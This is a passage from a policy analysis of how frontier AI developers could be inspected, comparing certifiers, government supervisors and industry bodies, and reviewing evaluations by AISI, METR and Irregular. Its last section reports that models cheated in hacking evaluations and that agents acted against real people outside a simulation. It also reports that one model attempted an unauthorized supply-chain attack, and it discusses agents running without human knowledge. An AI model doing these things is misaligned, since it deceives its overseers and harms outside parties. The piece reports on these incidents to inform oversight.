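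In-house inspection of the largest banks has not been a clear success either. FINMA reported that between 2018 and 2022 it made 108 visits to Credit Suisse and recorded 382 points that the bank needed to fix, 113 of them high or critical risks. Its rival UBS still had to rescue it in March 2023. FINMA's inspectors had found many problems but couldn't make the bank fix them. FINMA said that it had used its powers to the limit and asked for stronger ones, including the power to fine banks. Since the rescue, UBS has been alone in FINMA's top category, so FINMA now has a single dominant firm to watch, as the FAA does.

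### Audit firms and the 100-client line

American audit firms used to review one another. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect them instead. The SEC appoints the board's members, and listed companies and brokers pay for it, so the audit firms neither choose nor fund their inspectors. The board annually inspects the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, of which there are only about a dozen, and inspects the hundreds of other firms at least once every three years.

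The change drove out many of the smallest firms. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 clients left the market after the law passed. The auditors that left had done worse in earlier reviews than those that stayed, and their former clients' new auditors were more likely than the old ones to warn that a company might not survive. Inspection can therefore reduce the number of firms that need inspecting, which in this case made the industry safer but also more concentrated.

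Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors the board could inspect with those in countries that didn't allow its inspections. The auditors it could inspect issued more warnings, reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls, and allowed less earnings manipulation. This is good evidence that the prospect of inspection matters, though it doesn't show whether yearly inspections do more than inspections every three years.

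Inspectors found serious faults in 46 percent of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. The rates were 26 and 20 percent at the four largest firms and much higher at small firms. Annual inspection of the large firms may explain part of the difference, but those firms also have more specialists and better training. The board picks risky audits to examine, so these rates overstate the share of all audits with serious faults.

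The board's experience also shows how a few rich firms can improperly influence their inspectors. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired former employees of the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million over this and other misconduct. Inspectors had few comparable employers to move to, as one would expect from the theory of capture.

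### Nine inspection regimes compared

Stein and colleagues compared nine regimes, covering company accounts, aircraft, medical software, securities ratings, radio devices, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defense contractors and power grids, as well as European audits of large online platforms. They rated several conditions in each regime as low, medium or high, using a proxy for each condition. For example, they judged uncertainty about risks by the length of the relevant international standards and the share still in draft, and they treated invasive tests as a sign of costly checking. They also ranked the regimes by how much of the work public bodies do.

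The paper's data link public inspection much more closely to criticality than to market concentration. The average of its four criticality ratings has a rank correlation of about 0.9 with its ranking of public involvement, where 1 means the two orders match and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation for market concentration is only 0.45, leaving out defense contractors, whose own industry has no concentration score. With eight cases, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation at least that far from zero about a quarter of the time.

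Medical equipment is the most obvious exception. It has one of the lowest Herfindahl scores, yet public bodies are more involved than in any other regime except nuclear plants and aircraft. This is probably because a harmful device can injure many patients before anyone notices. Congress opened a private route in 1997 for some less risky devices, but few companies use it.

Several of the concentration scores also describe the wrong firms. The aviation score covers airlines, not aircraft makers. The score for radio equipment comes from a census of American industry, although foreign companies make a large share of the devices that the FCC's certifiers approve. The score for online platforms is an assumption that the paper also uses for AI.

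Some of the criticality ratings are odd as well. Stein and colleagues rate information about radio devices as highly sensitive, but their explanation refers to aircraft electronics, and the FCC publishes much of each application. For medical software, they base the potential for harm on an entry in Britain's national risk register about accidents with dangerous goods. Changing both ratings to "low" reduces the correlation only to about 0.8, so the main pattern remains. But they acknowledge that their cut-offs between low, medium and high are somewhat arbitrary and depend on the cases they chose, which makes a good fit easier to get.

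The paper's other main result is an estimate of how many inspectors AI would need. Stein and colleagues divided each public body's inspection staff by the revenue of the industry it covers, then multiplied by $25 billion, the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024. The table gives their inputs and recalculated ratios for seven regimes.

| Regime | Herfindahl index | Public staff | Industry revenue | Staff per $1 billion | Published estimate for AI |
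|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 1,500 | 36 | $0.36 billion | 100 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft | 1,030 | 1,822 | $63 billion | 28.9 | 600–900 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 211 | 11 | $0.81 billion | 13.6 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 191 | 1,207 | $184.6 billion | 6.5 | 100–200 |
| Radio devices | 557 | 8 | $9.7 billion | 0.8 | Under 30 |
| Securities ratings | 615 | 30 | $160.8 billion | 0.2 | Under 30 |
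| Company accounts | 138 | 2 | $145 billion | Under 0.1 | Under 30 |

Two of the paper's ratios don't match its own inputs. For nuclear cybersecurity it lists 66.67 staff per billion dollars, which is the ratio for 24 people instead of the 36 in its inputs. The correct ratio would imply 2,500 inspectors for AI, which is above the published range. For radio devices it lists 0.24, which comes from dividing by worldwide revenue instead of the American share. Correcting this ratio makes little difference to the estimate.

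Revenue is also a poor guide to how much inspection is needed. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17 billion. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) gives $10 billion for OpenAI. Together, the two companies took in more worldwide in one quarter than the whole American industry did in the year Stein and colleagues used. At that rate, the aircraft ratio would call for about 3,100 inspectors instead of about 720. The number of companies to inspect has not quadrupled, so most of that increase would serve no purpose.

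The nuclear and power grid rows have the opposite problem, because their revenue figures cover only what those industries spend on cybersecurity, a tiny part of what they earn. Dividing by the nuclear industry's total revenue would cut the ratio drastically. The published range of under 30 to 2,000 inspectors therefore depends heavily on which revenue one counts.

Stein and colleagues also asked 11 specialists in AI testing how many people each kind of test would need. This is a better way to estimate staffing because it depends on the amount of inspection work. If the risks turn out to be serious, four demanding kinds of test would each take 10 to 100 people for a month. Adding the smaller tasks gives roughly 47 to 430 person-months per model. If six developers each released four models a year that needed full testing, the work would take about 95 to 860 people. Giving each developer a team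 of 15 to 20, as at the largest banks in 2014, would take 90 to 120 people.

The specialists stressed how uncertain their figures were. Inspectors could also share some of the work with private certifiers. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies test models directly when the risk is critical and the testers need access to a model's inner workings. They would leave reviews of company management, most security audits and standard benchmark tests to a private market under public supervision. But their average score for how critical AI inspection is ranges from 1.7, a little above securities ratings, to 2.86, above nuclear plants, depending on the assumptions.

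## How many frontier AI developers there are, and who is to inspect them

Stein and colleagues assumed that six companies in the United States develop advanced AI. Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the number at five to ten. The federal government publishes no list, and the count depends on how lawmakers define a "frontier developer."

### Counting the firms

The clearest candidates are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (which makes the Grok models), the five companies that had the most computing capacity in 2025 and 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, has so far covered only American companies, and its estimates for Meta and Google DeepMind are especially uncertain.

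Legislators use a different measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. California, Illinois and the main bill in Congress all set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Grok-3 was probably the first model to cross it, in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). A company that has trained such a model is a frontier developer regardless of its revenue.

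In California and Illinois, the heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies qualify and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The estimate is rough, since the article also mistakenly says that no model had yet crossed the computing threshold. California's legislators first set the revenue threshold at $100 million and raised it to address opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That probably changed the count very little, because few frontier developers earn between $100 million and $500 million.

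The most detailed tests for classifying developers are in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July. Any company that crosses the computing threshold would have to publish reports on its models and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. A "large" developer also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, while a "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, puts the top tier at roughly five companies, presumably the five on Epoch AI's list.

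A company has to pass both the spending test and the revenue test to reach a higher tier. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before it had any revenue and still avoid the top tier. With no revenue, it would stay in the lowest tier. The Canary Institute post refers to Safe Superintelligence, a startup worth $32 billion that has published almost nothing about its work.

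| Legal test | Where it applies | Likely number of American firms |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | All frontier developers in California, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act | The five largest, plus others that may not have announced such a model |
| The same, and over $500 million in annual revenue | "Large" developers in California and Illinois | Five to eight |
| The same computing test, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | "Large" developers in the FRONTIER Act | Probably five to ten |
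| The same computing test, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | "Very large" developers in the FRONTIER Act | Roughly five |

### How the count could grow

Big technology companies are the most likely newcomers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a policy on severe AI risks by December 2025. Nine are American: the five largest developers plus Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and a startup called Magic. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia already have far more revenue than any of the laws requires, so any of them that trained a large enough model could enter the FRONTIER Act's top tier almost immediately. If all three did, the tier would grow to about eight companies.

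A fixed computing threshold will also take in more models as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI's median projection is about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2030, its conservative scenario gives about 60 and its aggressive scenario about 530. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. These are counts of models, and one company can train several a year. But ten companies would each have to train four such models a year to produce 200 in five years, so some of the growth would probably come from new firms.

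The number of models close to the frontier should grow much more slowly. Epoch AI's median projection is that only 11 models in 2030 will use more than a tenth of the computation of the largest training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that 14 to 16 models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest run through 2028. A threshold that rose with the largest run would keep the number of regulated firms small, while the fixed one could raise it to dozens.

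The FRONTIER Act leaves this choice to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. King objects that better algorithms may let a company match the leaders with less computation and so escape the law. By raising the thresholds, the Under Secretary could easily keep the number of regulated firms small enough to inspect, but couldn't lower them to add a small firm that turned out to be dangerous.

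The bill may also cover more developers than it first appears to. Its definition of a frontier model counts the computation used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning that a developer applies to an earlier model. If the earlier model can be one that another company trained, a startup that adapts a large open model could become a frontier developer. Epoch AI leaves such adapted versions out of its projections. The bill also covers entities in "interstate or foreign commerce", which could include Chinese developers whose models Americans use.

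The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. More than 30 models had passed it by June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. European regulators therefore have to plan for many more models than American regulators do.

### Auditors that the developer hires

American lawmakers have mostly turned to private certifiers, while the EU relies on government staff and some officials and executives want an industry body.

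| Plan | Who inspects | Number of firms in view | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Private auditor hired by the developer | Five to eight | Law, with audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Private verifiers and registered auditors | Any number, including firms far from the frontier | Law, with no duty to get an audit |
| Virginia SB 384 | Private verifiers, if the state adopts the idea | Any number | Study due November 1, 2026 |
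| FRONTIER Act | Private auditor for "large" developers, plus a licensed verifier for "very large" ones | Roughly five in the top tier | In committee |
| EU AI Act | European AI Office | Developers of dozens of models | In force |
| FINRA-style plans | Industry-funded body under a federal agency | A handful | Draft executive order stalled |

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, and from January 2028 each large developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law's rules on safety frameworks, which are documents explaining how developers manage catastrophic risks. According to the law firm Cooley, auditors must have appropriate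 expertise and avoid specified conflicts of interest.

The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state also receives the redacted copy, and DLA Piper found nothing in the law that explicitly entitles any state body to the full report. Gujarat's pollution auditors, by contrast, sent the regulator their complete readings, which could then be compared with the backchecks.

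Auditors can't find much when the framework they check against is vague. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that the five largest American developers have all published or updated fuller frameworks, but these sometimes lack numerical thresholds and don't make clear who has the authority to decide. If a company never states how much risk would make it withhold a model, auditors can't show that it exceeded its limit.

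California took a smaller step. The bill that became its 2025 transparency law originally required audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement after opposition. Governor Gavin Newsom has also signed two bills that prepare for audits but don't require them (CIO Dive). SB 813 sets out how private verifiers can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that states have enacted modest rules close to what companies already do, while more demanding bills have failed. Illinois and California fit that pattern.

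The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* required a legislative commission to study whether the state should set up a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI models against safety standards. The study had to cover whether measurable indicators of risk exist, since certification depends on them.

### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would require each large developer to have a yearly audit much like the Illinois one. Very large developers would also have to hire an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO's job is harder than the auditor's because the IVO must judge whether a company's framework is good enough, as well as whether the company follows it. The IVO would report on each company at least every six months, so five companies would mean at least ten reports a year.

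Several provisions would make it harder for a company to hide a bad result. The IVO would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't ask for changes first. The Under Secretary could read the unredacted report and order an extra assessment to reproduce its findings, much like a backcheck. An IVO that saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

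But the developer would still choose and pay its IVO. The bill's ban on payments that depend on the result covers only the yearly audits, and the bill leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to later regulation. It doesn't limit how often a company may switch IVOs or how much of an IVO's income may come from one client.

The bill's sponsors seem to have expected a shortage of IVOs. The duty to hire one would begin only a year after Commerce first licenses an IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement". GAO would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the AI industry. If no qualified IVO applied, the duty would never begin. But if Commerce licensed even one IVO with room for a single client, the duty would begin a year later for all five companies.

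If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. If it licensed the first IVO six months after that, developers would have until about the end of 2028 to hire one, and the first report could come as late as mid-2029.

The bill was referred to two House committees on July 23, the latest action listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Passing it could displace the Illinois audits before the first one takes place, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among those the bill aims to override.

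### The case for private verifiers

The idea behind the FRONTIER Act predates the bill. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI, in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to meet them. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would make certification voluntary and protect companies that opted in from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, focuses on what auditors need, including deep access to companies' confidential information. Fathom, a nonprofit, has promoted the IVO model in several states. It says it takes no money from corporations, including AI developers (Fathom).

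King favors IVOs mainly for their flexibility. Congress would not have to write technical standards that soon become obsolete, because the verifiers would update their own methods. The market would also attract insurance specialists and engineers who have left AI companies. In *Send them in*, Leicht argues that the American government has coped so far by reacting to each new model, but that this requires time between surprises, and recent ones have come too close together. Leicht thinks third-party oversight is the best way to keep up.

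These arguments are about expertise and speed, and private bodies may well be better than a federal agency at both. The argument about independence is weaker. King expects competition to produce good work because no developer wants an IVO that charges more or is known to be slow or incompetent. But Chilean drivers also wanted quick and cheap inspections, and the stations competed by passing more cars. King relies on Commerce to prevent this by revoking the licenses of biased or careless IVOs.

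The verifiers would also need methods that work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework and found that the blueprint's most important requirements, including third-party audits, depend on methods that don't exist yet. An IVO applying for a license would have to submit its own methods, and Commerce would have to decide whether they were adequate. Judging several untested proposals at once is difficult, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* expects the office to be unprepared and underpowered. An earlier draft of the bill authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center. The FRONTIER Act provides no money for the new office, and the fees companies pay would cover only the cost of a public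 registry.

### How many certifiers five to ten firms can support

The companies could easily afford several certifiers. If each certifier needed 30 specialists at $1 million a year apiece, three certifiers would cost $90 million a year, or $18 million for each of five clients. A company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier has averaged at least $1.7 billion a year in revenue, so its share would be around 1 percent of revenue at most.

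The problem is how much of a certifier's income comes from each client. The table shows this share for the certifier with the fewest clients, assuming that companies pay equal fees and spread themselves as evenly as possible among certifiers, and that the certifiers have no other business.

| Firms to inspect | One certifier | Two certifiers | Three certifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 50% | 100% |
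| 8 | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| 20 | 5% | 10% | 17% |

If each client had to supply less than 10 percent of a certifier's revenue, as the SEC requires of rating agencies, two AI certifiers would need at least 22 firms. The Australian guideline of 15 percent for auditors would require at least 14. An industry of five to ten firms can't support two specialized certifiers under either limit, or even one under the 10 percent limit.

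In the simplified model of certifier honesty, these shares are also the minimum chances of exposure needed to keep a certifier honest without a penalty. With five firms and two certifiers, the smaller certifier would stay honest only if at least half of its false passes were exposed. A single compulsory certifier wouldn't have this problem.

A penalty could make up the difference, but the FRONTIER Act would remove one of the main ones. It would protect licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model they assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. Without that protection, few certifiers might enter a market where one mistake could cost them billions. The main penalty for a false pass would then be losing the license. The bill requires Commerce to revoke the license if it finds that models the IVO verified didn't meet the standard,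 unless the IVO had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it. With one or two IVOs in the country, Commerce might be reluctant to make that finding, because the companies would have no one else to hire.

Extra assessments could raise the chance of exposure instead. If the Under Secretary had a second IVO repeat the assessments at three of the five companies each year, and it always spotted a false pass, the chance would be 60 percent. That would be enough even for the smaller of two certifiers. But each certifier would be checking its only competitor, knowing that the competitor would also check its work.

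IVOs could also reduce each client's share of their revenue by taking on other work. That work would have to come from outside the AI industry, because the bill requires IVOs to be independent of it. A large accounting or engineering company could do this, and might subcontract the technical parts to specialists, which the bill allows. This would reduce the cost of having several IVOs. But if two IVOs hired the same few specialists, a second opinion would be worth much less.

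These figures improve as the industry grows. If lower computing costs brought 30 companies into the top tier, each of two certifiers would have 15 clients and get less than 7 percent of its income from each. A law that sets up a competitive market of certifiers when there are only five companies therefore does so too early, because certifiers would have the most reason to please their clients in the first years, when the tests are least settled.

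### Government staff

The EU's AI Act puts the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, in charge of general-purpose models, which include the most capable ones, such as those behind ChatGPT. The office can request documents and test models itself, or appoint outside experts to test them. For some other high-risk systems, such as certain medical devices that use AI, the developer needs a certificate from a private body that a national government has approved. Public staff therefore oversee the few developers with the most novel risks, while private certifiers check many more firms with more familiar products.

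Wills gives the most thorough argument for doing something similar in the United States. Wills thinks supervision suits fields where regulators are uncertain, because it gives them flexibility and a chance to build expertise. This answers part of the Institute for Security and Technology's objection, because a supervisor can start work before anyone has a finished test. The drawback is that supervisors have real power and sometimes little oversight, as Wills acknowledges in a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, though Wills finds that they often use the power effectively.

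*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, agrees with much of this but calls the comparison with nuclear plants misleading. It argues that inspectors need extensive rights to information, and need to watch a company continuously and get to know it well over years, but don't have to be stationed in its offices. This is practical only when there are few companies. With five to ten, teams as big as the Federal Reserve's at the largest banks would total 75 to 200 inspectors. With 30, they would total 450 to 600, and the government would have to ration their attention as bank supervisors do.

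A small industry could fund its government inspectors through a fee on the companies, as fees on reactor owners pay for most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. At $1 million each, 200 inspectors would cost $200 million a year, about 0.2 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together would earn in a year at their pace in the third quarter of 2026. It would be harder to persuade Congress to let government employees earn anywhere near what AI companies pay.

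### An industry body under federal supervision

In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), Mark Thomas, a Harvard law graduate and former technology executive, doubts that Congress would ever do so. In April 2026, he proposed that the government supervise a self-regulatory organization like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Google published a similar plan in June, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called in July for an industry-funded standards body with federal supervision. Bloomberg then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version that would answer to the SEC.

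Thomas argues for an SRO on grounds of pay, speed and politics. Good AI engineers cost roughly $1 million a year, which an industry-funded body could pay. Its staff and members could write rules faster than an agency because they know the technology, though Thomas concedes that they might write one set and stop. The supervisor could therefore demand new rules by a deadline and write them itself if the SRO's response was inadequate. Thomas also argues that presidents could not dismiss an SRO's board at will, whereas the Supreme Court now lets them dismiss the heads of independent agencies, such as the NRC's commissioners.

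Membership would initially include any organization that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 operations. Foreign companies would have to follow the rules but would not get a vote. Thomas wants independent board members to outnumber those from industry by two or three, and each new independent member would need majority support from both groups.

With so few companies, this rule gives each of them a lot of influence. Thomas accepts that each founding developer might need its own seat at first. With six founders, the board would have six industry members and eight or nine independent ones, and any three companies could block a new independent member because approval would take four of the six industry votes. After that, members would elect the industry representatives together, which Thomas expects to stop any one firm from pushing rules that favor it. But if there were still only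 six voters, a few large companies could easily agree on candidates.

Thomas has a good answer to the worry that members would protect one another. AI developers are rivals, and a rule burdens some of them more than others, so someone will usually want it enforced. Most of the nuclear companies that set up INPO, by contrast, had local monopolies. But rivalry helps only when a rule affects companies differently. If a test delayed every company's next model by two months, all six might prefer to weaken it, and a group that small could easily organize to do so.

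Thomas would fund the body through a compulsory charge on companies that supply computing power, so it would not depend on any one company's fees. The suppliers would pass the charge on to their customers. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. A few companies would therefore collect much of the money, and one of them, Google, is a leading AI developer. But since none could withdraw, the charge is closer to the NRC's fees than to a certifier's income from its clients.

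Thomas says Congress has never given a direct regulator this combination of high pay, industry funding and freedom from normal procedures, but has often given it to self-regulatory organizations (SROs). The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is a middle course. Congress set it up as a nonprofit, so it can pay more than the civil service, but the audit firms it inspects have no say in who runs it. An AI version could offer the high salaries Thomas wants without giving five companies a say in who runs it, though its board would be more exposed to political pressure than an SRO's.

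None of the SRO plans has the force of law. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in August that officials had circulated a draft order calling for an SRO for companies with state-of-the-art models, but that the effort had stalled. Hassabis had wanted the body to start work before the end of 2026. Thomas thinks only Congress could make membership compulsory and the rules binding, but that the president could first sponsor a voluntary version under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government emergency powers over industry. Federal agencies could then refuse to buy from companies that didn't follow the SRO's standards. That would put some pressure on companies, but a developer that earned little from government contracts could decline to join.

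## What public and private evaluators of frontier AI have done so far

Almost no law yet requires outside checks on American AI developers, but several organizations already do some by agreement with the companies. The two public ones are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization inside a British government department, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US Commerce Department. The most prominent private one is METR, a California nonprofit. Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, or secretly work against the people directing them. Irregular, a security company, measures how well models can hack.

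None of these evaluators is a certifier. They have no agreed standard to certify against, and a developer can release a model regardless of what they find. Their record is fairly good evidence of how well each kind of body can find things out, but much weaker evidence of how lenient each would be if a company needed its approval.

### Staff, money and output

AISI began in 2023, when the British government put an initial £100 million into the task force that became the institute. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, and by the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, by its own count. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft cooperate with it voluntarily.

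CAISI has a smaller public record. In late 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it and AISI jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In July 2026 the two institutes tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models.

METR relies on donors, and its *Progress Report* (2026) credits them for a round of hiring in the first half of the year. Between March and November 2026, METR published at least nine assessments of frontier developers or their models. Seven covered only Anthropic, one covered only OpenAI, and the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. In that report, METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly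 could on a small scale, but could not hide a large operation from a company that was looking for it.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, divides evaluators' work into producing facts, such as test scores, and analyzing evidence that someone else has produced. He puts METR's and AISI's dangerous-capability tests, CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek, and Apollo's scheming tests in the first group. METR's reviews of companies' risk reports belong in the second. Shlegeris thinks the two jobs need different skills and that one organization need not do both. Counting reports is a poor way to compare AISI with METR, since a good review may need only a few experienced people while a good test may need a large engineering team.

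### Running out of hard tests

AISI tests models' hacking ability by having them try to break into simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one range, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. The institute then spent five months building a much harder range, called Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps.

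AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, a test network, in all 12 runs. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Zero Energy had stronger security than the earlier test network and no planted way in. But it had no active defenders, a setup error gave the models extra starting access, and OpenAI's safeguards were off, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do.

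The test shows that a public body can build a demanding evaluation and use it quickly. It is weaker evidence that AISI can find what a developer has missed, because OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking at launch, and AISI supported that rating afterward. The confirmation is still useful to outsiders, who otherwise had only OpenAI's word.

Zero Energy also stopped being able to measure the best models the first time AISI used it, because a test that a model passes every time can't show how much further its abilities go. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's chief executive had expected the range to last much longer. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so all 12 runs cost roughly $2,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of five months of work by security engineers.

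In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and also could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It said it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. It judged that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend and probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgment relied partly on information from Anthropic.

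Irregular's tests left more room at the top. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Attacks on real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Attacks on real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Attacks on real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Full attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

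The difficulty labels are rough, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. But Irregular and AISI used different tests and both found a large jump between the same two models, so neither result is likely to be a fluke. This is the closest the record comes to one evaluator rechecking another. Both evaluators also worked with the model's developer and had similar reasons to stay on good terms with it.

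More money would help with only some of these problems. AISI found that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, so someone has to check how a model got its score. It also found that limiting an agent's computing power can make the agent look less capable than it is. Weak evaluators can also cause harm themselves. In one AISI test, agents took sustained action against real people and organizations outside the simulation. AISI later analyzed why Claude Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorized software supply-chain attack. The institute disclosed the incident itself and has since tightened security, though it says some of this work remains. A private evaluator that made the same mistake might face lawsuits, while the main consequences for AISI are probably political.

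### Reviewing the company's own evidence

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the catastrophic risks of its models, and METR reviewed two parts of it. The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), dealt with misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

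METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on November 5 and covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research faster than people can manage. METR again agreed that the risk from models as of July 15 had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

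The public and private versions of the August report differ on how much AI sped up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the public version described a large speedup, but one of less than two times. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The numbers are close, but the public version made the conclusion look firmer than Anthropic believed it was.

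METR looks fairly independent, judging by its willingness to report unwelcome findings. It concluded that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its claim of very low risk (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026)). Anthropic planned changes to that report, and METR (2026) reviewed those too. In March, METR (2026) had likewise reviewed two versions of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. So a private reviewer with no legal powers may be able to get a company to revise what it publishes.

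METR has accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about the August models, but little depended on that conclusion. METR could not have delayed anything if it had decided that the risk was high, and nobody knows how METR or Anthropic would behave in that case.

### Who can edit the findings

METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. METR doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it does need Anthropic's permission to see anything that isn't public. Anthropic accounted for seven of METR's nine assessments, so most of METR's recent work has depended on its cooperation. Anthropic can threaten to withhold access much as a certifier's client can threaten to withhold fees, and METR's donors can't replace that access.

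The terms of that access changed quickly during the fall, as three of METR's assessments show.

| Published | What METR could use | Anthropic's rights over the text | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1 | Ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Review and edit | METR approved the final text |
| October 20 | The private risk report alone | Veto publication or redact any part | Redacted nothing |
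| November 5 | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

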